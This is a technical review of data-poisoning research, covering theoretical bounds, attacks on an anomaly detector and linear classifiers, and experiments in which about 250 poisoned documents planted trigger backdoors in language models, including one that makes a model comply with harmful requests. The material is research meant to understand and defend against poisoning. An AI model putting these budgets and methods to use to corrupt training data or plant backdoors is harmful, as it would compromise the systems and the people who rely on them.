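A spam filter illustrates why. Suppose 10% of mail mentions an invoice, and these messages are either all spam or all legitimate, but the filter cannot tell them apart. The rest of the mail is easy to classify. Among 1,000 honest training messages, about 100 mention an invoice. The attacker adds 100 more with the opposite label, making up 9.1% of the new total of 1,100. The training data now contains 100 invoice messages labelled spam and 100 labelled legitimate, and it would look exactly the same if the true label were the opposite. Whichever label the filter gives invoice messages, it is wrong in one of the two cases, with an error of 10%. Kearns and Li call this technique the method of induced distributions,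 since the attacker makes two different truths induce the same distribution of examples. The formula comes from setting the attacker's share of the training data, $\nu$, equal to the share made up of honest invoice messages, $e(1-\nu)$.

The argument assumes that the filter gives all invoice messages the same label. A filter that chose each label by coin toss would misclassify only 5% of mail in either case. The argument also assumes that the errors are malicious. If careless users mislabelled 20% of the invoice messages at random, about 80 of the 100 would still carry the right label, and the learner could identify it by majority. Kearns and Li note that learners can tolerate much higher rates of random label noise than of malicious errors.

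The limit applies to the best possible learner, and ordinary learners can break at a much smaller share of corrupted data. For instance, the classifier that subtracts one class mean from the other reversed completely when an unrestricted attacker controlled one point in 21. The limit is also for a guarantee that holds on all distributions, so a learner may withstand a larger share on data with no rare, disputed group.

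Just below the limit, learning is possible but expensive. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner whose attacker falls short of the limit by a gap $\Delta$ needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{e}{\Delta^2} + \frac{d}{\Delta}$$

examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class of possible rules is. With $e = 0.1$ and an attacker share of 8.1%, the first term is about 1,000. At 9.0% it is about 100,000.

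Limits on computing time can further lower the share of corrupted data a learner can tolerate. Kearns and Li give fast algorithms that tolerate the highest possible share for some classes of rules. For rules that require every condition in a list to hold, they prove that approaching that share quickly, with a rule of the same form, is at least as hard as improving the known approximations for set cover, the classic hard problem of covering a collection with as few sets as possible.

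In this model, the attacker can corrupt only a randomly chosen set of examples. Under "nasty" noise, the attacker sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to corrupt. In the invoice example, this attacker needs to relabel only 50 of the 100 informative messages, or 5% of the sample instead of 9.1%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that nasty noise is always at least as hard to learn under as malicious noise, and that theorists knew very little about it. Until that paper, nobody had shown that a learner could efficiently turn a modest chance of success into a high one under nasty noise, which is routine with clean data.

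### A detector that keeps learning

Kearns and Li consider an attack on a learner that has to work for any data. We can calculate much more precisely how much corrupted data it takes to break one specific learner, such as the traffic detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed.

The best single move against its running centre is a planted point at the edge of the accepted radius $r$, in the direction of the malicious input. Earlier moves don't affect how far the next one can shift the centre, so repeating this move is also the best long-run plan. Write $D$ for the distance the centre has travelled, in units of $r$. If the attacker supplies all the traffic and the detector's memory has a fixed size $n$, then after $i$ planted points

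$$D = \frac{i}{n}$$

Progress is linear, so twice the distance costs twice the points. A detector that never forgets is much harder to move. Each new point then has less weight than the one before, and

$$D \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Solving for $i$ gives $i \ge n(e^D - 1)$, where $e is now the base of natural logarithms. With $n = 100$, moving the centre by 2 radii takes at least 639 points instead of 200, and moving it by 5 takes more than 14,700 instead of 500. But a detector that never discards old points also stops adapting to legitimate changes in traffic, which was the reason to keep updating it.

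Kloft and Laskov looked for a safer rule for discarding stored points. Discarding a random point gives the attacker the same linear progress on average, and discarding the oldest is no better. A more promising rule discards the stored point nearest to the new one, so that planted points mostly replace each other. The attacker can still find the best place for each point by solving a small optimisation problem. In simulations with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 dimensions, the attacker's progress was again linear, and it was faster in more dimensions. In high dimensions, this rule was less secure than the simple one.

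The ceiling that honest traffic puts on the attack also has a general form. When the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the points, and the detector accepts all the honest ones, the expected displacement after $i$ arrivals of either kind is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i\,\right]$$

The term in square brackets approaches 1, so the centre never gets beyond $\nu/(1-\nu)$ on average. With $n = 100$ and a 10% share, the centre covers half of that distance within 77 arrivals and then slows down. To reach a distance $D$, the attacker needs a share of at least $D/(1+D)$, which is Kearns and Li's formula with distance in place of error. The formulas match because in both cases the attacker has to offset the clean data, whose effect is proportional to their share.

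If the detector can reject honest traffic, but the operator restores a safe copy and stops updating whenever the false alarm rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the ceiling becomes

$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For a 10% share, the ceiling is 0.117 radii if $\alpha$ is 0.5%, slightly above the 0.111 with no rejected traffic. If the operator tolerated 10% false alarms, the ceiling would roughly double to 0.235.

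The experiments used 2,950 web requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks of 20 types, produced with the penetration-testing tool Metasploit. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences in it. When the detector held 250 requests in memory and the attacker controlled all the traffic, the attacker never had to replace more than 35% of those requests (fewer than 90). An attacker with partial control needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of attack. These shares are small because the attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. In a simulation of the attack with the highest threshold, 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

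So an attacker who supplied 5% to 15% of the traffic could break this detector, though on a busy site that is a lot of traffic. The calculation assumes that honest traffic stays scattered around its original centre. If honest traffic drifts in the attacker's direction, the attacker needs to supply less.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Both of these limits are shares of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a rule for what that share should be in any given task. If the most data-efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, the conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of size $N$. For example, if $n$ is 500 and $N$ is 50,000, the lethal dose is about 100 examples, or 0.2% of the training set, up to a constant factor.

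The intuition is that a random batch of $n$ examples from such a training set contains about one poisoned example. If the attacker poisons more examples, nearly every batch large enough to learn from is contaminated. If the attacker poisons fewer, many batches stay clean, and a defender can train a separate classifier on each batch and combine their predictions by vote. Such partition-and-vote defences tolerate on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples, so if the conjecture is true, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of that number.

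The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and may both insert and remove examples. Each insertion or removal counts as one modification, so changing a label counts as two. The conjecture applies to one input at a time, because inputs differ in difficulty. In Wang and colleagues' example of handwritten digits, a 1 is easy to learn, but a 6, 8 or 9 takes more examples and should therefore be easier to poison.

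The proof of the rule uses a task in which $k$ equally common kinds of picture each have their own label, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which kind. If $k = 10$, the learner needs on the order of 10 clean examples before it is likely to have seen the kind it will be tested on. Now suppose it gets 1,000. An attacker can pick one of the ten labels at random and swap it with the test picture's correct label throughout the training set, which changes at most about 200 examples. The learner has no other information about the labels, so its answer changes with them. It is right only if the attacker happened to pick the correct label, and the chance of that is one in ten, no better than guessing. With $k$ kinds, the clean data required grow in proportion to $k$, and the share that the attacker must corrupt shrinks in proportion to $1/k$.

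A similar argument to Kearns and Li's applies more generally. Suppose two possible truths give different answers for some input, and let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the data they produce, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Telling the two apart takes at least on the order of $1/\delta$ clean examples, and an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing about $\delta N$ of the $N$ training examples. In the invoice example, $\delta$ is 0.1. Ten honest messages contain one about an invoice on average, and an attacker can hide the truth by corrupting roughly a tenth of the data.

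That argument gives only a minimum for $n$, and the actual value is much higher for noisy labels. Suppose that 55% of the examples of some input carry the right label and 45% the wrong one. A majority vote needs about 100 examples to be right 84% of the time, so with 10,000 examples the conjectured lethal dose is around 100. But the right label leads by about 1,000 votes, so the attacker has to change about 500 labels. If the split is 50.5% to 49.5%, the vote needs 10,000 examples for the same accuracy. With a million examples, the conjectured dose is still 100, but the attacker has to change about 5,000 labels. The gap has grown from 5-fold to 50-fold and keeps growing as the split gets closer to even, so no constant factor can correct the formula. $N/n$ is therefore not a universal upper limit, because a defence can tolerate more corruption than that when labels are very noisy. It is a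 better guide where the input almost determines the label, as in most image collections.

The larger practical problem is that $n$ is usually unknown, because nobody can prove that a given image classifier is the most data-efficient one possible. If the best known learner needs 5,000 examples and an undiscovered one needs 500, the true ceiling is ten times higher than it seems. The conjecture is more useful for predicting how the budget scales. If the task stays the same and the training set grows tenfold, the best defence should tolerate ten times as many poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar 2021 result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, which shows that a defence is possible in principle whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the data set.

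### Why 250 documents were enough at every size

Language models trained in the ordinary way do not get safer like this. Souly and colleagues tested how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and the team trained three models for each configuration. A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

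The team measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing among at each step, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035%, about 22 times as large a share, for the smallest model, trained on its standard amount of data.

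Larger models learn more from each example, so in principle greater skill at learning could have cancelled out greater dilution. But Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of data, and the amount of clean text made little difference there either. They then tried other settings:

- Starting from a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, they planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. Poison rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. When poisoned examples were packed densely into each training step, the model needed more of them, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate steps.
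- In fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required.
- Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model, mattered more. Lowering it sixteenfold raised the requirement from 20 examples to 90.

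The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour, one kind of poisoned document and one way of training. The attack with 100 documents failed, but a better-designed set of 100 might work.

A backdoor that works in a raw model may not survive in the version released to the public. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened the backdoor, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training of a commercial model, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. They also studied only simple behaviours. A backdoor that makes an AI agent take harmful actions in a specific situation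 might need more data.

These results are consistent with the lethal dose conjecture, because the conjecture is about the best possible defence and these models had none. Between the standard training sets of the smallest and largest models, $N$ grew about 22-fold, so for a fixed $n$ the number of poisoned documents that the best defence can tolerate should have grown as well. Ordinary training may still break at 250 documents even if some other procedure could withstand thousands. If the conjecture is right, the gap between ordinary training and the best defence widens as training sets grow. That gap would be hard to close, because splitting the data of a large language model into many parts and training a separate model on each would be very expensive and would make each model worse.

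The count matters here, and the share matters in the traffic detector, probably because the amount of honest data that contradicts the poison differs. Every honest request pulls the detector's centre back. In the invoice example, 100 false labels had to cancel 100 true ones, and ten times as much honest mail would have required ten times as many false labels. But when a trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the training data, the poison has no honest examples to cancel, so adding clean text hardly weakens what the model learns about the trigger. A few dozen opposing examples quickly weakened the backdoor, which fits this explanation, although Souly and colleagues did not test it directly.

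A poisoning budget therefore needs to be stated as both a fraction of the data and a number of examples. A budget of 0.1% is 50 examples in a set of 50,000 but a million in a set of a billion, and for a backdoor those are very different attacks. A count alone, such as 250 documents, is just as misleading for an attack that has to outweigh the clean data.

### Damage that grows as a power of the poison rate

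Poison can also make a model worse in general, and there the share matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned passages, some containing random characters and others switching to French. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size and length of training. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, approximately followed a power law,

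$$\Delta \approx C\,\nu^{a}$$

where $\nu$ is the poisoned share of the tokens. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. It matters a great deal for the defender. Cutting the poison from 1% to 0.01% reduces the damage by a factor of 10,000 if $a$ is 2, by 100 if it is 1, and by only 10 if it is 0.5.

The simplest theory predicts an exponent of 2. If a share $\nu$ of the data sits at a point 10 units from the true centre, the estimated mean moves by $10\nu$. When the loss is the squared distance from the truth, it rises by $100\nu^2$, so 1% poison raises the loss by 0.01 and 2% raises it by 0.04. The same happens in any model whose loss is a smooth bowl around its best setting. A little poison shifts the learned parameters by an amount proportional to $\nu$, and because the bottom of the bowl is flat, the damage grows with the square of that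 shift. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training loss and the clean risk are analytic (smooth enough to equal their own power series) and the clean solution is a proper minimum of both. Special cases can give a higher whole-number exponent, but never a fractional one.

A model that stops training before it reaches the bottom is still on a slope, which adds a term proportional to $\nu$ and can make the exponent 1. Fractions require something that is not smooth. Halder and colleagues obtain them from data with heavy tails, where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information, together with a learner that clips extreme values at some level $\tau$. Suppose the probability of a value above $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$. Clipping throws away real information and causes an error proportional to $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. A higher clipping level loses less, but it lets the poison pull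 harder, with an error proportional to $\nu\tau$. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, which happens at $\tau = \nu^{-1/q}$. Squaring the resulting error gives

$$\Delta \propto \nu^{\,2 - 2/q}$$

The exponent is 1 for $q = 2$ and 1.5 for $q = 4$. As the tails get lighter, $q$ grows and the exponent rises back toward 2.

This calculation assumes plenty of clean data for every feature. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, each feature has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can ruin it. The poison rate then determines how many features the poison damages instead of how badly it damages each one. The total damage is proportional to $\nu\tau^2$ instead of $(\nu\tau)^2$, and the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$, or 0.5 for $q = 2$. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas.

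The link to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time acts like clipping, because a model learns some directions in its parameter space so slowly that training ends before it has fully learned them. Measurements on one model with 168 million parameters showed the heavy-tailed pattern the argument requires, but other steps remain assumptions. Some of the damage may also come from the poisoned models seeing less clean text, since they trained on the same total number of tokens as the clean models. That alone would cause some damage roughly in proportion to $\nu$.

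The experiments used higher poison rates than most backdoor studies, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold at very low rates. If it did, the general damage from a fixed number of poisoned documents would shrink as the training set grew, for any positive exponent. With an exponent of 1, the same 250 documents would do about 1/22 as much general damage to Souly and colleagues' largest model as to their smallest, although the backdoor worked equally well in both.

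## Which learners, data sets and examples are easiest to poison?

The same poisoning budget can greatly raise one classifier's error rate and barely affect another's. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, added 3% poison to the training data of several linear SVMs. With no defence, a spam filter's error rate rose by 31.9 percentage points, while that of a classifier for telling handwritten 1s from 7s rose by only 2.4. Such differences can come from the data, the learner or the particular inputs that the attacker wants mislabelled. Some known risk factors are supported by proofs, mostly for simplified cases, and the rest by correlations from experiments.

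### Two classes on a line

Suya and colleagues calculate the exact damage the best possible attack does in one simple case. Every input is a single number, and the two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same spread. Training determines the classifier's threshold and which side of it is positive. The attacker can add points numbering up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the clean data, with either label and anywhere between $-u$ and $u$.

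If the positive class is on the right, the best attack adds only positive points at $-u$ and negative points at $u$. With the threshold at 0, each of these points has a hinge loss of $1+u$ under the correct classifier and none under a reversed one. The learner reverses its classifier once the poison's total loss exceeds the extra loss that reversal causes on the clean data.

Suppose the class centres are at −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. The average hinge loss on clean data is 0.08 for the correct classifier and 3.00 for the reversed one, a gap of 2.92. With 3% poison, reversing the classifier requires $0.03(1+u) \ge 2.92$, so the attacker must place points about 96 units out. If the centres are at −0.5 and 0.5, the gap is only 0.83, and 27 units are enough. An attacker who can't place points that far out can only shift the threshold slightly. For the well-separated classes, 3%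 poison moves it by about 0.12 and raises the error rate from 2.28% to 2.36%.

The proof fixes the size of the classifier's weight at 1, which makes the damage jump when the rule reverses. In simulations without that restriction, the damage grew gradually with $u$ because extreme poison pushed the learner towards a smaller weight.

### The same three quantities in real data

A linear classifier also puts every input on a line, by giving it the score $w \cdot x$. This lets Suya and colleagues define three quantities for data with any number of features:

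$$\text{Sep} = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[w \cdot x \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[w \cdot x \mid y=-1]\,\big|$$

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{p_+ \operatorname{Var}(w \cdot x \mid y=+1) + p_- \operatorname{Var}(w \cdot x \mid y=-1)}$$

$$\text{Size} = \max_{x \in C} w \cdot x - \min_{x \in C} w \cdot x$$

Projected separability (Sep) is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. Projected standard deviation (SD) is the spread of scores within each class, weighted by how common that class is. Projected constraint size (Size) is the range of scores available to the attacker within the constraint set $C$.

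In the three-word spam filter with weights $(2, 1, -2)$, suppose spam scores 3 on average and legitimate mail −1, so the separability is 4, and suppose the spread is 1. If an email can contain each word up to five times, scores run from −10 to 15 and the constraint size is 25. Counting each word at most twice would cut the size to 10. Doubling all the weights and the threshold would double all three quantities without changing any label, so comparisons between data sets use the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

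For the hinge loss, leaving regularisation aside, the bound on the risk after the best possible attack is

$$R(f_{\text{pois}}) \;\le\; L(f_{\text{clean}}) + \epsilon\,(1 + \text{Size})$$

where $L$ is the average hinge loss on clean data. The proof is short. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the poisoned classifier's error rate is at most its average hinge loss on clean data. Adding its loss on the poison can only make the total larger. The learner chose this classifier because it has the smallest total, so the clean classifier's total is at least as large. And no poisoned point can cost the clean classifier more than $1 + \text{Size}$, provided its boundary passes through the constraint set.

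If the spam filter has a clean hinge loss of 0.05, the bound at a 3% budget is $0.05 + 0.03 \times 26 = 0.83$, which is a bound of 83% on the error rate. With the cap of two occurrences per word, the bound falls to 38%. Separability and spread affect the bound through the clean loss, which is small when the classes are compact and far apart.

### Real data sets at a 3% budget

Suya and colleagues ran four of the strongest published attacks on linear SVMs and kept the worst result for each data set. The table gives error rates in per cent and increases in percentage points. Each MNIST row covers a pair of handwritten digits, Adult predicts income from census records, Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains spam and legitimate emails. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the decision boundary.

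| Data set | Clean error | Increase | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error doesn't predict vulnerability. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error in the table and the largest increase in error from poisoning. The Adult classifier gets more than a fifth of its cases wrong without any attack, yet poisoning adds only 3.2 points. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better, though they rank Dogfish and MNIST 4–9 in opposite orders.

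Adult fits the pattern only because the table's ratios leave out test points that the clean classifier gets wrong. With all test points included, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although poisoning does a tenth as much damage to Adult as to Enron. Suya and colleagues argue for measuring only the points the classifier gets right, because only those can become new mistakes. That is reasonable, but when the clean error is high, the prediction depends on which points are measured. Ratios computed on the full test set match the final error rate better than they match the increase in error.

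Comparing seven data sets can show only a correlation, so the team also ran an experiment on MNIST 1–7, letting poisoned pixels take values up to 10 instead of 1. The poisoned images are then no longer valid, but the clean data and Sep/SD are unchanged. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the increase in error from poisoning rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. This is good evidence that constraint size matters by itself. It also distinguishes constraint size from the quantity in the lethal dose conjecture, because the amount of clean data a learner needs doesn't depend on where an attacker may put poison.

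The effect of separability is harder to isolate. In another test, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55 and the increase in error grew to 8.1 points, but Sep/Size also fell, to 0.12. When the wider pixel range alone lowered Sep/Size to 0.12, the increase was only 3.6 points, so the lower separability probably accounts for much of the difference.

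MNIST 1–7 could still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. At 3% poison, the best attack raised its error to 3.6%, but the computed upper bound is 20.1%. For Dogfish, the figures are 8.7% and 34.9%. These upper bounds are approximate because they assume that error on the training data is about the same as on test data. The attacks are also known to be imperfect, because several did less damage on Enron with a larger budget, which never happens with an optimal attack.

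Suya and colleagues tried extending the ratios to neural networks by treating the last layer as a linear classifier. For small networks of similar design, the ratios correctly ranked CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, as more vulnerable than MNIST. The ratios failed when the networks differed. A deeper network, ResNet-18, separated the CIFAR-10 classes better than the small network separated the MNIST digits, but the best attack raised ResNet-18's error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the small network.

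### Weights that poison cannot produce

The learner's loss function also limits what poison can do. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when an attacker can make a learner arrive at a chosen set of weights $w$. Training settles where the average gradient of the loss is zero, since otherwise a small change to the weights would lower the loss. At the attacker's chosen weights, the clean data usually has a nonzero average gradient, and the poison has to cancel it:

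$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \epsilon\, g_{\text{pois}}(w) = 0$$

In least-squares regression, which predicts numbers by minimising squared errors, one extreme point can have a gradient of any size in any direction. If inputs are unbounded, any nonzero amount of poison can produce any weights. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that noise in the data and uncertainty in the predictions largely determine whether hard-to-detect poison succeeds against regression.

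Classifiers have some protection. Logistic regression uses the loss $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. The gradient of one point, multiplied by $w$, is $-m/(1+e^m)$. A positive value means that the point favours shorter weights, as badly misclassified points do. A negative value means that it favours longer ones, and the value never falls below about −0.28, however extreme the point. The poison can therefore balance the clean data only if

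$$\epsilon \;\ge\; \frac{w \cdot g_{\text{clean}}(w)}{0.28}$$

Suppose the attacker's weights give every clean point a margin of 1 or −1 and mislabel 30% of them. The average of $w \cdot g$ over the clean data is $0.3 \times 0.731 - 0.7 \times 0.269 = 0.031$, so the attacker needs at least 11% as many poisoned points as clean ones. If the weights mislabel half the points, the attacker needs at least 83%.

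This limits an attacker's ability to reach particular weights, but it doesn't directly limit the damage. Halving the weights in the example changes no labels but reduces all the margins to 0.5 or −0.5. The average of $w \cdot g$ then becomes negative, and there is no longer a minimum budget. To bound the error rate, a defender would have to check every set of weights that does unacceptable damage.

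Still, the result helps explain why poisoning is weaker than tampering with a model directly. Lu and colleagues compared an attack that overwrites the weights of a small image network with one that adds 3% poison to the training data. Overwriting cut accuracy on MNIST by 24.8 points and poisoning cut it by 1.1, even though the poison changed the weights more. Some of that gap came from a weak poisoning attack. Lu and colleagues' improved method, also with 3% poison, cut MNIST accuracy by 9.6 points, which is the figure Suya and colleagues quote.

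### How fast a learner picks up a backdoor

A backdoor needs a learner flexible enough to fit the trigger as well as the ordinary task. Cinà and colleagues measure this by adding the poison gradually. Their learner minimises

$$L(\text{clean data}) + \beta\, L(\text{poison}) + \lambda\,\rho(w)$$

where $\rho$ is the penalty on complicated classifiers. With $\beta = 0$ the learner ignores the poison, and with $\beta = 1$ it gives the poison its full weight. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on test inputs that carry the trigger, with the attacker's label treated as correct, against $\beta$. A curve that drops steeply means the learner picks up the backdoor quickly.

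The backdoor learning slope summarises the start of the curve in one number between −1 and 1:

$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\bigg|_{\beta=0}\right)$$

The slope is 0.06 if the loss on triggered inputs falls at a rate of 0.1 per unit of $\beta$, 0.5 if the rate is 1, and 0.94 if the rate is 10. For learners with a convex loss, such as SVMs, this rate can be calculated with influence functions, without retraining on the poison.

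Cinà and colleagues also track how the backdoor changes the weights, using the length of the weight vector and its change of angle, $\nu = \frac{1}{2}(1 - \cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the weights before and after poisoning. Like the earlier angular score, $\nu$ runs from 0 to 1. Both measures apply only to convex learners, because the effect of a weight in a neural network depends on its layer.

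The experiments used pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1,500 training images per pair. Weaker regularisation, a larger share of poison (from 1% to 20%) and a larger or more visible trigger all made the curves steeper. Flexible classifiers learned the backdoor quickly even from a small share of poison. Strong regularisation slowed the learning, even when the share was large. Linear classifiers needed longer weight vectors to learn the backdoor, and in the digit example the large new weights were in the corner containing the trigger.

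For some settings of the learner, clean accuracy was high and backdoors mostly failed. Doubling the side of the trigger shrank this range of settings, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a linear classifier must shift its score by 2 whenever the trigger appears. If the trigger is a 3 × 3 patch of pixels that all equal 1, the sum of squared weights is smallest when each of the nine pixels has a weight of 2/9, which gives $4/9 \approx 0.44$. A 6 × 6 patch spreads the same shift over 36 pixels, which reduces the sum to 0.11. A penalty on squared weights that is strong enough to prevent the classifier from learning the smaller trigger may therefore not prevent it from learning the larger one.

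Cinà and colleagues conclude that designers should regularise as much as they can while accepting a small loss of accuracy. The paper isn't entirely consistent, since one sentence places the safe region for linear classifiers at weak regularisation. The advice is best supported for SVMs with an RBF kernel, where the safe settings combined strong regularisation with a smooth kernel.

The slope is much less useful for neural networks. In eight tests on the image networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, every slope was between 0.995 and 1, while the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label ranged from 42% to 95%. The slopes are so close partly because the arctangent maps all steep curves to values near 1. But two ResNet-18 models, trained with 5% and 15% poison, had the same slope to four decimal places and attack success rates of 42% and 88%.

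The larger ResNet-50 learned backdoors more readily than ResNet-18. With 5% of the data poisoned and 10 passes through the data, the success rate was 72% for ResNet-50 and 42% for ResNet-18. Extrapolating from this to very large models would be risky, because in Souly's experiments on language models, a 22-fold increase in parameters hardly changed the number of poisoned documents required.

### When a penalty helps and when it hurts

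The form of the penalty matters as well as its strength. LASSO penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero, so the learner also selects features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights and tends to spread weight over many features.

In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked LASSO and ridge regression models trained to detect malicious PDF files from 114 keyword counts. Each training set had 300 files, and the attack adjusted its poisoned points step by step to increase the learner's loss. At 20% poisoning, LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%, and ridge regression did slightly better.

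The damage to feature selection appeared much sooner. The team compared the top $k$ of $d$ features before and after the attack with a stability index,

$$I = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

where $r$ is the number of features that both selections share. Two random selections of 30 features out of 114 share about eight on average, which gives an index near 0. Sharing 20 gives 0.55, and sharing all 30 gives 1. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's index fell almost to zero, so its selection resembled the original one no more than a random choice would.

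Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression resisted poisoning better because it spreads its weight more evenly, so each training point has less influence. They also point out that LASSO's reputation for robustness is based on how it handles random noise. A learner that uses few features varies less from one random sample to another, but poison pushes every sample in the same direction.

Their attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the actual training set, but access to the training set sometimes matters. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that in some LASSO problems, an attacker who sees the training data succeeds easily, while one who doesn't almost always fails. Each data set in these problems has one "unstable" feature that a few poisoned points can make LASSO select, and only an attacker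 who sees the data can identify it. The PDF experiments suggest that keeping the data secret may offer less protection in real problems.

The best strength for a penalty depends on the attack. Suppose a learner estimates a quantity whose true value is 1 by minimising the average squared error plus $\lambda w^2$. Its estimate $w$ is the training average divided by $1+\lambda$. On clean data, $\lambda = 0$ gives the right answer and $\lambda = 3$ gives 0.25. If poison has raised the average to 4, $\lambda = 0$ gives 4 and $\lambda = 3$ gives the right answer. A defender with a few trusted measurements could find a suitable $\lambda$ by testing several values against them. But the penalty can't undo every attack. If poison had pulled the average down to −2, increasing $\lambda$ could only move the estimate closer to 0.

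Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found the same pattern in several classifiers. Fixing the penalty strength in advance could hurt performance, while learning it from a small trusted data set reduced the effect of poison, for both absolute-value and squared penalties. An earlier paper, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), adds that attacks which treat the strength as fixed overestimate how much damage the attacker can do, because a learner that tunes the strength will adjust it in response to the poison.

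### Some images are much easier targets than others

Vulnerability to targeted attacks can also vary with the input that the attacker wants mislabelled. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to make a ResNet-18 give each one each of the nine wrong labels. They made eight attempts at each of the 900 combinations of image and label. The attacker knew the training data and the network design, and could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images without changing their labels.

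The average success rate was 78.94%, but few settings were close to average. In 58.67% of settings the attack always succeeded, and in 17.44% it succeeded less than 40% of the time. An attacker who can choose any target will choose an easy one and succeed more often than the average, while an attacker who needs to change one particular image will succeed less often if that image is hard.

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to identify the easy targets without attacking them. Their simplest measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of checks during clean training at which the network labels the image correctly:

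$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{checks with the correct label}}{\text{training runs} \times \text{passes per run}}$$

Each check comes after one full pass through the training data. With 100 runs of 40 passes each, an image that gets the right label at 3,600 of the 4,000 checks has an EPA of 0.9.

The team then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, making 72,000 attacks in total. For planes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA images. EPA distinguished easy targets from hard ones better than the network's final confidence did. In one comparison, the network's average confidence was at least 99.8% for each of two groups of planes, yet the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time on the group with an average of 0.925.

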